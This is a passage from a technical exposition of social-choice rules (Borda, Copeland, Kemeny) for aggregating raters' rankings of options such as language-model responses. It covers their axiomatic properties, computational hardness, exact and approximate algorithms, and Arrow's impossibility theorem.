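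Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that every Condorcet-consistent rule has this problem when there are three or more options. Brandt and colleagues give a proof with nine raters. Six of them are spread evenly around a cycle, with two ranking the options A>B>C, two B>C>A and two C>A>B. A rule that treats raters and options alike must declare a three-way tie. Of the other three raters, two say B>A>C and one says A>B>C, so B is their Condorcet winner. Reinforcement for winners therefore requires B to win when the groups are pooled. But among the nine, A beats B by 5 to 4 and C by 5 to 4, so Condorcet consistency requires A. (If a rule breaks the six raters' tie in favor of some option other than B, relabeling the options in the second group produces the same contradiction.)

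Only scoring rules, including those that use further scores to break ties, satisfy reinforcement for winners while treating all raters alike and all options alike. In 1974, Young had singled out Borda's rule by similar reasoning, adding two conditions called faithfulness and cancellation. Faithfulness means that if there is only one rater, that rater's first choice wins. Cancellation means that if every head-to-head comparison between options is a draw, all the options tie.

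The case of three options shows why cancellation leads to Borda. Two raters who say X>Y>Z and Z>Y>X split evenly on every pair, so cancellation requires X and Y to have equal scores. X gets the points for one first place and one last place, and Y gets the points for two second places, so a second place must be worth exactly halfway between a first and a last, as it is under Borda.

Young and Levenglick proved the same kind of result for Kemeny's rule, but with reinforcement applied to whole rankings. Kemeny's is the only rule that satisfies reinforcement, treats all options alike and meets a Condorcet condition. Under this condition, a consensus ranking never puts an option directly above one that beats it, and if two neighboring options draw, swapping them gives another consensus ranking.

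Their proof first shows that such a rule can depend only on the majority margins. Suppose two groups of raters, P and Q, have the same margins, and a third group, R, has the opposite margins. If Q and R are combined, every pair draws and all rankings tie, so adding them to P leaves P's result unchanged. P and R cancel out in the same way, so adding them to Q leaves Q's result unchanged. Both additions produce the same combined group, so P and Q must have the same result. The rest of the proof uses geometry to show that the rule must choose rankings by Kemeny's total distance.

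The Condorcet condition is essential for singling out Kemeny's rule. *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings* (2024) keeps reinforcement and equal treatment of options, adds continuity, and replaces the Condorcet condition with a proportionality requirement for cases where raters submit only two different rankings. The only rule that meets these conditions minimizes the sum of squared distances to the raters' rankings. This is the "mean" that Young rejected in favor of Kemeny's median.

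*The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) derives Kemeny's rule for three options without assuming reinforcement. A rule must choose a Kemeny ranking if it reproduces the majority order whenever majority preferences contain no cycle, no rater can gain by misreporting a ranking, and some additional conditions, mostly of symmetry, hold.

Brandt and colleagues observe that critics seldom fault Condorcet-consistent rules for lacking reinforcement. But this lack matters in practice, because a developer who checks each batch of data separately can't assume that an option winning every batch will also win when the batches are pooled.

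### When taking part backfires

A rule satisfies participation if no rater gets a worse winner by submitting a ranking than by staying away. Borda's rule satisfies it if ties are broken in a fixed order. A new rater gives more points to the options they rank higher, so if the winner changes, the rater prefers the new one.

In 1988 the economist Hervé Moulin proved that with four or more options, no Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner satisfies participation. His proof used 25 voters. Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, translated the problem into logical formulas for a computer to solve and showed that the impossibility already holds with 12 voters. Twelve is the minimum, because they also used the computer to construct a Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation with four options and up to 11 voters.

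Kemeny's rule runs into trouble with just four raters. Suppose that they rank four options as follows:

| Rater | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | W>X>Y>Z |
| 2 | X>Y>Z>W |
| 3 | Y>Z>W>X |
| 4 | Z>W>X>Y |

Each option comes first in some Kemeny ranking, so a tie-break has to choose the winner. If it chooses Z, which rater 1 ranks last, rater 1 would have done better to abstain. The only Kemeny ranking for the other three raters is Y>Z>W>X, so Y would have won, and rater 1 prefers Y to Z. Because the profile is symmetrical, the same is true for whichever rater ranks the tie-break winner last.

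Moulin's theorem covers only rules that always name a single winner, but Brandt and colleagues point out that Copeland's rule violates participation even when it can return ties instead of breaking them. They also report that, with four or more options and enough raters, a rater can sometimes get a better result by submitting their ranking in reverse under any Condorcet-consistent rule that picks a single winner, which never happens under Borda's rule.

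Paid raters are unlikely to abstain for strategic reasons, but the theorem still means that adding an honest ranking with Y above Z to their data can change the winner from Y to Z.

### Should a cycle cancel out?

The mathematician Donald Saari has defended Borda's rule in works such as *The Optimal Ranking Method in the Borda Count* (1985). Applied to the nine raters, the argument associated with him is that the six spread around the cycle favor no option as a group, because they put each one first, second and third equally often. Adding them to the other three should therefore not change the result. Under Borda's rule B stays ahead of A, by 11 points to 10, but in the pairwise comparisons A overtakes B.

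Any set of majority margins divides in just one way into a cyclic part and a remainder that contains no cycle. The eleven raters' margins around their cycle are 3, 7 and 1, which average 11/3. Subtracting 11/3 from each removes the cyclic part and leaves B ahead of A by 2/3, A ahead of C by 8/3 and B ahead of C by 10/3. This gives Borda's ranking, B>A>C. Borda's rule is equivalent to majority voting on the remainder for any profile, because the remaining margin between two options is always the difference between their total margins, divided by the number of options.

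The Condorcet reply is that the cyclic part consists of real preferences. Four of the six raters who supposedly cancel out prefer A to B. If C were withdrawn, they would help A beat B by 5 to 4 among the nine. They cancel out only if C's position is allowed to affect the choice between A and B, although C loses to both. (Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids this kind of influence, and Kemeny's rule doesn't escape it entirely either.)

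The reply is stronger when the list of options is arbitrary, such as when a developer samples a few responses from a language model. The number of responses a rater places between X and Y then depends partly on which responses were sampled, including any near-duplicates, so it is weak evidence of how much the rater prefers one to the other. The case for Borda's rule is better when the list is fixed and a lower place reflects a stronger dislike. Of the five raters who together gave Y 7 points and X 6, two put X last and none put Y last. A group that wants to avoid outcomes some members strongly dislike might reasonably choose Y.

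### The three rules compared

In this table, participation assumes four or more options and a tie-break that leaves one winner.

| Property | Borda | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a majority's first choice first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Puts a Condorcet winner first | No | Yes | Yes |
| Never puts a Condorcet loser first | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reproduces the majority order when there is no cycle | No | Yes | Yes |
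| Keeps a group that beats all other options above them | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement for whole rankings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement for winners | Yes | No | No |
| Participation | Yes | No | No |
| Uses the sizes of the margins | Always | Never | Only when there is a cycle |

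## What does each ranking cost to compute?

Borda's and Copeland's rankings require only counting and sorting. Kemeny's requires a search, and no known method keeps that search short for every profile.

### Counting and searching

With n raters and m options, Borda's rule adds up nm point awards, then sorts the m scores in about m log m steps. Copeland's rule needs the winner of every pair of options. Counting each rater's preference in every pair takes n × m(m − 1)/2 comparisons when the rankings are full, or on the order of nm². If the table of pairwise counts already exists, Copeland scoring takes only about m² steps.

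The obvious way to find Kemeny's ranking of m options is to compute each of the m! possible rankings' total disagreement with the raters and pick the ranking with the least. Twenty options have about 2.4 × 10^18 rankings, so a computer that checked a billion per second would need 77 years.

A technique called dynamic programming avoids most of this work by solving the problem for small sets of options first. Suppose that the options in a set S fill the top places. Their best order doesn't depend on the order of the options below them, so the computer needs to remember only the lowest cost for each set:

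best(S) = the minimum, over each option x in S, of best(S without x) + the sum of n(x,y) over the other options y in S

Here x is the option that comes last within S, and n(x,y) is the number of raters who rank x above y. For the eleven raters, the best order of each pair is A>B with 4 disagreements, B>C with 2, and C>A with 5. Placing C below A>B adds 6 + 2 disagreements, for a total of 12. Placing A below B>C gives a total of 14, and placing B below C>A gives 18. A>B>C has the lowest total, so it is Kemeny's ranking.

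Twenty options have about a million subsets, and the method needs about ten million steps, which take well under a second. But each additional option doubles the number of subsets. For 100 raters, the amounts of work compare as follows:

| Options | Borda: points to add | Copeland: pairs to count | Kemeny: subsets | Kemeny: rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 4,500 | 1,024 | 3.6 million |
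| 20 | 2,000 | 19,000 | 1 million | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 122,500 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 3.0 × 10^64 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 495,000 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 9.3 × 10^157 |

InstructGPT's contractors ranked at most nine responses at a time. An exact Kemeny ranking can be found by working through every subset of the options, and nine options have only 512 subsets, so all three rules are practically instant at that size. The difference in computing time matters for lists of dozens or hundreds of options, such as search results.

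### What NP-hardness means

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. "Is there a ranking with a total distance of at most 12?" is such a question, because a computer can add up a given ranking's disagreements with the raters in polynomial time.

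A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. To prove that a problem is NP-hard, researchers usually give a reduction, a quick way to translate any case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new one.

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick proved in 1989 that computing Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard. They started from the feedback arc set problem, which involves finding the fewest arrows to reverse to rid a graph of cycles. Any pattern of arrows is the majority graph of some profile, so a fast method for Kemeny's rule would also solve that problem.

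This proof needs many raters. Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues (2017), in *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting*, recount that for m options, the number of raters needed to produce every possible majority graph grows in proportion to m/log m. Three raters cannot produce every majority graph on eight options. But when someone combines results from several search engines, the engines are the raters, and there are only a handful of them for hundreds of pages. The 1989 result left open whether Kemeny's rule was hard in such cases.

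Dwork and colleagues proved in 2001 that four raters are enough to make the problem hard. Peters gives a simple reason, crediting Bachmeier and colleagues. Adding a new option in the middle of every arrow doesn't change the smallest number of reversals, and four raters can produce any graph modified this way.

Finding out who comes first appears to be harder still. Producing a ranking is enough to show that it has a total of at most 12 pairwise disagreements with the raters, but showing that A comes first in a Kemeny ranking also requires showing that no other ranking has fewer disagreements. Hemaspaandra, Spakowski and Vogel proved in 2005 that this problem is among the hardest that a computer could solve in polynomial time if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once.

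### The three-rater problem

With two raters, the problem is easy. Each pair they disagree about adds 1 to the total disagreement whichever item is ranked higher, so each rater's own ranking is a Kemeny ranking. How hard the problem is with three raters remained an open question for 25 years.

Hardness is more difficult to prove for an odd number of raters because no pair can be tied. Four raters can split 2–2 on a pair, so the majority graph can omit an arrow wherever the proof requires a gap. With three raters every pair has an arrow, and the reduction has to work despite the unneeded ones. Researchers didn't know until the mid-2000s that the feedback arc set problem is still hard when every pair has an arrow. Bachmeier and colleagues then showed that seven raters could produce a slightly altered version of the graphs in one of those proofs, by Vincent Conitzer. Adding two raters with exactly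 opposite rankings changes no majority margin, so hardness for seven raters implies hardness for every larger odd number, which left only the cases of three and five raters open.

Language models found hardness proofs for both cases in July 2026. Peters had been asking models for some time to prove hardness for five raters, with little success. He then gave the problem to OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, along with the papers by Conitzer and by Bachmeier and colleagues, and told it not to reuse Conitzer's graphs. It found a complicated proof after working on its own for about 6 hours and 45 minutes. Claude Fable 5 made little progress on three raters, but GPT 5.6 used its notes to find a proof in roughly four hours. Peters and the models then simplified that proof and formalized it in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer.

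The reduction starts from the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Peters represents each point by a "vertex gadget" of six blocks of options, which can be numbered 1 to 6. Lower-numbered blocks beat higher-numbered ones, with three exceptions: 4 beats 1, 5 beats 2 and 6 beats 3.

These arrows contain three cycles that share no arrows: 4→1→2→4, 5→2→3→5 and 6→3→4→6. Any ranking must contradict at least one arrow in each cycle, so it contradicts at least three. Only the orders 1-2-3-4-5-6 and 4-1-5-2-6-3 contradict exactly three. The gadget is therefore a switch, with one of these orders for left and the other for right. Three raters can produce it by ranking the blocks 1-5-6-2-3-4, 2-4-6-1-3-5 and 3-4-5-1-2-6.

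Each link in the network adds two options. One can be placed with less disagreement if at least one end of the link is set to left, and the other if at least one end is set to right. Both reductions are possible only when the ends are on opposite sides, so the ranking with the least total disagreement gives the largest cut.

The blocks have to be very large, so that breaking a gadget never improves the ranking. Peters's formula turns a network of ten points into a profile of nearly 900 million options. Smaller blocks might also work, but the proof gives no reason to think that three people ranking thirty options would produce a hard case.

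*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves the same result independently of Peters, also by reduction from maximum cut. It also shows that deciding which option comes first and checking whether a given ranking is a Kemeny ranking are both hard with only three raters. No known method can therefore always confirm a Kemeny ranking quickly.

### Agreement makes the problem easy

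Madarasi also found that the hard cases cannot occur when more than two thirds of the raters agree on the order of each pair. The majorities then cannot form a cycle, so Kemeny's ranking is the majority order.

To prove this, suppose that majorities of more than two thirds of the n raters prefer x to y, y to z and z to x. The sizes of these three majorities add up to more than 2n. But a rater with a transitive ranking can belong to at most two of them, so the total is at most 2n, which is a contradiction. When every pair has an arrow, three of the options in any longer cycle form a cycle themselves, so longer cycles are impossible too.

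Such cycles were already known to be impossible when more than two thirds of raters agree on every pair. Madarasi showed that the same threshold applies to computation, because the problem is NP-hard if the guaranteed majority is two thirds or less. With ten raters, majorities of at least 7–3 on every pair make the problem easy, while a guarantee of only 6–4 allows hard cases. With eleven raters, every majority would have to be at least 8–3, and in the running example only the 9–2 majority for B over C is that large.

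The condition is hard to meet because it applies to every pair, including options of nearly equal quality. But the problem is also easy with smaller majorities if they contain no cycle, because it only requires sorting the options by the majority order.

*Cycles and Intractability in a Large Class of Aggregation Rules* (Zwicker, 2018) traces the difficulty of computing Kemeny's ranking to the cyclic part of the majority margins, which Borda's rule cancels out. If the cyclic part is zero, Kemeny's ranking is the same as Borda's. The difficulty also depends on how detailed the result has to be. If it only has to place one winner above all the others, without ordering them, minimizing pairwise disagreements selects Borda's winner. If it has to sort the options into three ordered classes, the problem is NP-hard, even when raters also use only three classes.

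### Finding the exact ranking

Davenport and Kalagnanam, in *A Computational Study of the Kemeny Rule for Preference Aggregation*, point out that NP-hardness concerns only the worst case and may not reflect how hard practical problems are. Several exact methods take advantage of this.

One method is branch and bound, which builds rankings step by step and drops a partial ranking once it can't lead to a better result than the best one found so far. This requires a lower bound on the number of disagreements with the raters. The simplest is the total of the minority votes, which is 11 for the eleven raters. Davenport and Kalagnanam improve this bound by looking for majority cycles of three options that have no pair in common. Any ranking must contradict at least one majority in each cycle, so they add each cycle's smallest margin to the bound. The eleven raters have one cycle, whose smallest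 margin is 1, so the bound rises to 12. A>B>C has 12 disagreements, so it is optimal, and the other five rankings don't need to be checked.

Integer programming hands the problem to general-purpose software. For each pair of options, a variable x(a,b) equals 1 if a ranks above b and 0 otherwise. The program minimizes the number of disagreements under two kinds of constraint:

- x(a,b) + x(b,a) = 1 for every pair
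- x(a,b) + x(b,c) + x(c,a) ≥ 1 for every three options, which rules out cycles

The number of constraints grows with the cube of the number of options. For 300 options, there are about 8.9 million constraints of the second kind.

Splitting the problem into smaller parts often makes a Kemeny ranking easier to compute. If every option in a group beats every option outside it, Kemeny's rule ranks the group above the rest, so the computer can order the two sets separately. Betzler, Bredereck and Niedermeier show in *Partial Kernelization for Rank Aggregation* that a single option can also split the problem if it wins or loses each of its comparisons by a majority of at least three quarters. Its position relative to every other option is then settled, which divides the remaining options into those above it and those below it. They also show that this rule can fail for any threshold between two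 thirds and three quarters.

The rule leads to a fixed-parameter algorithm, meaning one whose running time rises steeply only with one feature of the input. Here that feature is d, the average number of pairs of options that two raters order differently (their Kendall tau distance). Betzler and colleagues can quickly reduce any set of rankings to one with fewer than 11d options. If d is 2, fewer than 22 options remain, however long the original list was, and dynamic programming can handle that many. Using such reductions on web-search and sports data, they found exact Kemeny rankings of more than 100 options within milliseconds.

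Phung and Hamel (2025), in *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules*, settle individual pairs instead. If a ranking puts y above x although a majority prefers x, one could move x to just above y or y to just below x. Either move gains x's margin over y but may go against majorities involving the options in between. If the margin is large enough, at least one of the moves must improve the ranking, so x comes above y in every Kemeny ranking. Each settled pair leaves fewer options that could lie between other pairs, so repeating the test may settle more pairs.

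In an example with four raters and eight options, the method settles 24 of the 28 pairs. The raters split 2–2 on the other four, and either order is optimal. The method can handle problems with up to a thousand options when combined with integer programming or with splitting into groups.

### Settling for a nearby ranking

When an exact search takes too long, a ranking that is faster to compute may be close enough. An approximation algorithm has a factor of 2, for example, if the total disagreement between its ranking and the raters' rankings is never more than twice the lowest possible.

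Even copying a randomly chosen rater's ranking gives an expected total distance from the raters' rankings of at most twice the minimum. The distance between two raters' rankings is at most the sum of their distances to Kemeny's ranking, and averaging over all pairs of raters gives the factor of 2. For the eleven raters, a random choice gives a total distance of 13.8 on average, compared with the minimum of 12.

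Let K be the average distance from Kemeny's ranking to the raters' rankings. Sorting by Borda score gives a ranking whose average distance to the raters' rankings is at most 5K. Coppersmith and colleagues proved this in 2010, and *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) extends the proof to cases in which the order of some pairs is fixed in advance.

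1. Compare each option's place in Kemeny's ranking with its average place on the raters' lists. The differences add up to at most 2K, because each disagreement about a pair accounts for at most one place for each of the two options.
2. Borda's rule sorts the options by average place, and no other ranking's places are closer to those averages in total. Borda's places therefore also differ from them by at most 2K.
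3. Borda's and Kemeny's places then differ by at most 4K in total. Two rankings never order more pairs differently than this total, so they disagree on at most 4K pairs.
4. Each of these pairs adds at most 1 to the average distance, so Borda's average distance is at most K + 4K = 5K.

Borda's ranking has 15 pairwise disagreements with the eleven raters, 1.25 times the minimum. That is worse than the average for copying a random rater, but this profile is tiny and built around a cycle. Guarantees of this kind are a poor guide to typical performance, since judging by them would place Borda's rule below a method that ignores all the raters but one.

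Copeland's ranking, with ties broken arbitrarily, has at most 4 times as many pairs out of order as the Kemeny ranking. The ranking that minimizes the total difference in places, instead of the number of pairs out of order, has at most twice as many. An approximation scheme, which is a family of algorithms, can get within any chosen percentage of the optimum in polynomial time, but Betzler and colleagues call it impractical.

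Random-pivot sorting, an adaptation of quicksort, produces a ranking whose expected number of pairwise disagreements with the raters is at most twice the minimum. It picks an option at random, places the options that beat it above it and the rest below, then repeats this within each part. The eleven raters' majorities form a cycle, so the result depends on which option is picked first. Starting from A gives C>A>B, with 18 disagreements; starting from B gives A>B>C, with 12; and starting from C gives B>C>A, with 14. The average is about 14.7.

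Local search improves a ranking from another method. It moves one option at a time to the position that creates the fewest pairwise disagreements with the raters' rankings, and stops when no move reduces the total. For example, moving A up one place in Borda's ranking, B>A>C, gives Kemeny's ranking, A>B>C. But local search can miss a better ranking if no single move improves the current one.

### A comparison of 104 algorithms

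In *Experiments with Kemeny Ranking*, Ali and Meila (2011) ran 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on 49 datasets. Thirty-seven of the datasets came from sending queries to four search engines, with about 315 results per query. Another contained 16 runs of women's giant slalom with 59 skiers, and the rest were artificial.

The integer program found the exact optimum every time. On 100 nearly random rankings of 50 options, it took about 20 seconds on eight processor cores, while local search reached the optimum or came close about 100 times faster. Borda's rule was faster still. The paper reports that the total disagreement between Borda's ranking and the raters' rankings was at most 2.5 percent above the optimum, although its conclusion mentions possible improvements of up to 10–12 percent from methods that need more computation. Even the larger figure is far below the factor of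 5 that the theoretical guarantee allows. Copeland's rule usually took longer than Borda's and came closer to the optimum.

Ali and Meila found that the best choice of algorithm depends on how much the raters agree, and they distinguish three situations.

One study recommends Borda's rule when consensus is strong, because many algorithms then find Kemeny's ranking and Borda's rule is fast. Consensus can be strong even when individual judgments are poor. In some of the study's artificial data, the noise is equivalent to judging a pair correctly with a probability of only about 0.525 in the Mallows model.

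When consensus is weak, raters agree about only part of the ranking, typically the top, as in the search-result and skier data. In these cases, a longer search finds noticeably better rankings. The paper recommends integer programming if there is time for it, and otherwise local search or a branch-and-bound search with limited memory.

When raters have no consensus, their rankings are close to random or come from groups with different views. Kemeny's ranking is then hardest to compute exactly and least meaningful. One additional rater can change it, and very different rankings can have almost the same number of disagreements with the raters. In one artificial dataset, the ranking used to generate the data had about 6 percent more disagreements than the best ranking found, so fewer disagreements did not mean a ranking was closer to the truth. If someone still has to choose a ranking, Ali and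 Meila suggest a fast rule. To summarize what people think, they recommend reporting that no single ranking does so and looking for groups whose members agree.

We can judge whether a longer search is worthwhile by dividing the number of pairwise votes that Borda's ranking contradicts by the total number of minority votes, since every ranking contradicts at least that many. If the ratio is close to 1, a search can't improve the ranking much. For the eleven raters the ratio is 15/11, or about 1.36, and a search does find a ranking that contradicts only 12 votes. But a high ratio doesn't guarantee improvement, because in some cycles Borda's ranking is already optimal.

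The number of raters also matters. In experiments with 50 options, Phung and Hamel split the options into blocks of up to 16 and solved each block exactly. Their best-performing variant found an optimal ranking in all 100 artificial profiles with 20 raters, but in only 26 with five raters. Even with five, its rankings averaged only 0.15 percent more disagreement with the raters than the optimum.

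### When the options are model responses

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so collecting human judgments becomes a bigger burden than searching for a ranking. All three rules need only the table of pairwise counts, but people have to supply the judgments that fill it. A thousand responses to one prompt form 499,500 pairs, so three judgments per pair would mean about 1.5 million judgments.

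If raters compare only some of the pairs, finding the ranking that contradicts the fewest judgments is still no easier in the worst case, because arrows can be missing, just as they can with an even number of raters. The best ranking may also not be unique, since swapping two neighboring options that nobody has compared doesn't change the number of contradicted judgments. A unique best ranking of m options therefore requires direct comparisons of all m − 1 neighboring pairs, and the developer doesn't know in advance which pairs those will be.

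Random-pivot sorting reduces the number of comparisons by using earlier results to choose which pairs to compare next. For 300 options, it needs about 2,600 of the 44,850 pairs on average, if the majorities contain no cycle. But the developer has to collect judgments in rounds, and one wrong majority early in the process can put an option in the wrong part of the ranking.

Borda's and Copeland's rules remain fast to compute with sparse data, but their scores become harder to interpret. An option that appears in more comparisons has more chances to collect wins. Using the percentage of wins corrects for this, but still favors an option that mostly faced weak opponents.

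A reward model needs neither a full table nor a search over rankings, and sorting responses by their rewards can never produce a cycle. (Researchers have also developed smooth versions of the Kemeny and Copeland objectives that can be used to train such scores.)

A computer can fit the Bradley–Terry model efficiently when the list of options is short and each option has its own score. Finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, so sorting by the fitted scores can't always give that ranking unless every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

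## What does Arrow's theorem prove, and what does each rule give up?

Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules each fail some reasonable requirement, so it is natural to look for a better rule that fails none. Arrow's theorem shows that this search can't succeed. With at least three options and at least two raters, no aggregation rule meets all of these conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
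- Ordering: the result is a complete and transitive ranking, in which ties may occur.
- Unanimity: if every rater prefers x to y, the consensus ranking puts x above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): the consensus order of x and y depends only on how each rater orders x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no rater whose every preference prevails, whatever the others think.

Geanakoplos (2005), in *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, restates this result by saying that any rule that meets the other four conditions is a dictatorship.

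### Why the conditions appeal

Most of the conditions are modest. A rule should handle any set of rankings, because nobody can be sure which ones raters will give. Its result should not be cyclic, because a cycle gives no basis for choosing among the options in it. Non-dictatorship is far weaker than equal treatment, since it allows one rater's ranking to count a hundred times as much as another's, as long as the other raters can sometimes outvote that rater.

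IIA, the demanding condition, is usually defended as a way to prevent spoilers, which are options that can't win but change who does. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin 2024) gives an example modeled on the 2016 Republican primaries. Forty percent of voters rank Trump>Kasich>Rubio, 35 percent Kasich>Trump>Rubio and 25 percent Rubio>Kasich>Trump. Plurality voting elects Trump, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to Trump. If Rubio's supporters had moved Rubio to last place, Kasich would have won with 60 percent of the first places. No voter changes how they order Kasich and Trump between the two cases, so a rule that satisfies IIA must order those two candidates the same way in both.

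IIA also saves effort. To decide between two responses, a developer would need to ask raters only about those two.

Arrow's independence condition compares two profiles with the same options but different ballots. People often confuse it with a requirement about deleting options. Brandt and colleagues retell a case of deletion that the Roman senator Pliny the Younger described in AD 105. The Senate had to acquit, banish or execute some prisoners. Acquittal had the most supporters but no majority. A senator who wanted a harsh punishment withdrew the proposal to execute them. Its supporters moved to banishment, which won. In Arrow's setting, all three proposals would stay on the list and only the senators' opinions of execution would change.

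Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, show that if deleting an option never changes how a rule orders the others, the rule satisfies IIA. If each rater orders x and y the same way in two profiles, deleting all the other options leaves identical ballots and therefore the same result. The deletions didn't change the order of x and y, so the rule must also have ordered them the same way in both original profiles. The reverse doesn't follow from Arrow's condition alone, because a rule could use one method for three options and another for two.

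### A short proof for rules that treat everyone alike

Three raters are enough to show the conflict if the rule must treat all raters alike and all options alike. Suppose they rank the options A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, so that every pair splits 2–1. Under IIA the rule can use only that split, so it must settle every pair the same way. The result is a cycle whether the majority or the minority wins every pair, so the rule must declare every pair tied. By IIA, it must then declare a tie whenever three raters split 2–1 on a pair.

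Now suppose two raters say A>B>C and one says B>C>A. A ties with both B and C, because each pair splits 2–1. But all three raters prefer B to C, so unanimity puts B above C. No transitive ranking fits these results.

### The full proof

Arrow's theorem is stronger because it assumes only that there is no dictator. In his first proof, Geanakoplos finds the dictator of any rule that meets the other conditions by looking for a rater who can move any chosen option, Y, from the bottom of the consensus ranking to the top.

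1. If every rater puts Y either first or last, the consensus ranking also puts Y first or last. Suppose it didn't. Then some option X would be level with Y or above it, and another option Z would be level with Y or below it. Let every rater who has X above Z move Z to just above X. Y is at one end of every list, so nobody's order of X and Y changes, and nobody's order of Y and Z does either. By IIA, X is still at least level with Y, and Y with Z, so by transitivity X is at least level with Z. But every rater now prefers Z to X, so unanimity puts Z above X, which is a contradiction.

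2. Some rater can move Y from the bottom of the consensus ranking to the top. Start with a profile in which every rater puts Y last. By unanimity, the consensus ranking does too. Let the raters move Y to first place one at a time. When all of them have done so, unanimity puts Y first, so at some point Y must leave the bottom. Call the rater whose move causes this P. Y is at one end of every list throughout, so by step 1 it goes straight from last place to first.

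3. P is a dictator over every pair that doesn't include Y. Take two such options, X and Z, and suppose that P prefers X to Z while the others order them however they like. Let P place Y between them, giving X>Y>Z. Let the raters who moved before P put Y first, and those after P put Y last. Every rater now orders X and Y as they did just before P's move, when Y was at the bottom of the consensus, so the consensus puts X above Y. Every rater orders Y and Z as they did just after P's move, when Y was at the top, so the consensus puts Y above Z. By transitivity, X is above Z. By IIA, this result can't depend on where anyone placed Y, so X is above Z whenever P prefers X to Z.

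4. P is also a dictator over pairs that include Y. Take Y and any other option X, and repeat the first three steps with a third option, Z, in the role of Y. This gives a rater Q who is a dictator over every pair without Z, including X and Y. But P's move in step 2 changed the consensus order of X and Y while everyone else's ballot stayed the same. If Q were someone else, Q's preference between X and Y would not have changed, and neither would the consensus. So Q is P.

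Steps 1 and 4 need a third option. With only two options, majority voting meets every condition when the number of raters is odd, and also when it is even if draws count as ties.

The argument fails for Borda's rule because the rule violates IIA. Suppose two raters say B>A>C and A>C>B. Each puts B first or last, but B finishes in the middle of the Borda ranking, with 2 points to A's 3 and C's 1. If both raters move C above A, as in step 1, the scores become 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A. B now ranks above A, although neither rater changed their order of A and B.

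### How the three rules break IIA

The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules work with any set of rankings, and all three satisfy unanimity. If every rater prefers x to y, then x beats y directly and does at least as well as y against every other option, because anyone who ranks y above a third option also ranks x above it. None of the rules has a dictator, because they treat all raters alike. When they return a single ranking, it is transitive. By Arrow's theorem, all three therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

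The eleven raters show this with two changes to the same four ballots. Five raters say A>B>C, four say B>C>A and two say C>A>B. Suppose that the group of four changes its ranking:

| Ranking given by the group of four | Borda (scores of A, B, C) | Copeland | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| B>C>A (original) | B>A>C (12, 13, 8) | Three-way tie | A>B>C |
| B>A>C | A>B>C (16, 13, 4) | A>B>C | A>B>C |
| C>A>B | A>C>B (16, 5, 12) | C>A>B | C>A>B |

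If the four raters switch to B>A>C, no rater's preference between A and B changes. Yet Borda's rule moves A above B, because these four raters now place B only one position above A instead of two. Copeland's rule, which had tied A and B, now ranks A above B because C no longer beats A.

Kemeny's rule keeps A above B after this switch, but it breaks IIA if the four raters switch to C>A>B. They preferred C to A before and still do, so C leads A by 6 to 5 in both profiles. In the original profile, Kemeny's rule ranks A above C despite this majority, because it is the narrowest in the cycle. After the switch, everyone prefers A to B, so the cycle disappears and the rule ranks C above A. Copeland's rule also breaks IIA, since a tie between A and C becomes a win for C.

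Majority voting on each pair separately satisfies IIA because it uses only the votes on that pair, but its results can form a cycle, which breaks the ordering condition. With an odd number of raters, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give the same order as pairwise voting whenever there is no cycle, so they can break IIA only if at least one of the two profiles being compared contains a cycle. Borda's rule can break IIA even when neither profile contains a cycle.

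*Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025) suggests that the lesson of Arrow's theorem is plausibly that IIA is too strong, and notes that no ranked voting method in practical use satisfies IIA. The two main responses are to limit the profiles the rule has to handle or to replace IIA with a weaker condition.

### Preferences along a line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black found that a common pattern of preferences, called single-peaked, rules out cycles. In this pattern, the options can be arranged on a line, such as three tax rates from low to high. Each rater has a favorite point on the line and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. Raters can have different peaks but must share the same line.

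With three options, this means nobody ranks the middle one last. Someone who wants a low tax prefers the medium rate to the high one, and someone who wants a high tax prefers the medium rate to the low one.

To see why this prevents cycles, take any three options and call them Left, Middle and Right. Suppose majorities prefer Left to Middle, Middle to Right and Right to Left. Everyone who prefers Left to Middle must rank Right last, since nobody ranks Middle last. This majority therefore prefers Left to Right, so a majority can't also prefer Right to Left. The same argument rules out a cycle in the other direction.

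With an odd number of raters, pairwise majorities therefore always produce a transitive ranking. The top option is the favorite of the median rater, whose peak has as many other raters' peaks to its left as to its right. The median rater and everyone to the left form a majority, and they all prefer the median rater's favorite to any option further right. The same argument applies to options further left.

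The eleven raters don't have single-peaked preferences, because each option is last on someone's list. If the two C>A>B raters ranked the options C>B>A instead, B would never be last and could go in the middle of the line. Five raters would then have their peak at A, four at B and two at C. The sixth of the eleven, counting from A's end, would be at B, which would beat A by 6 to 5 and C by 9 to 2.

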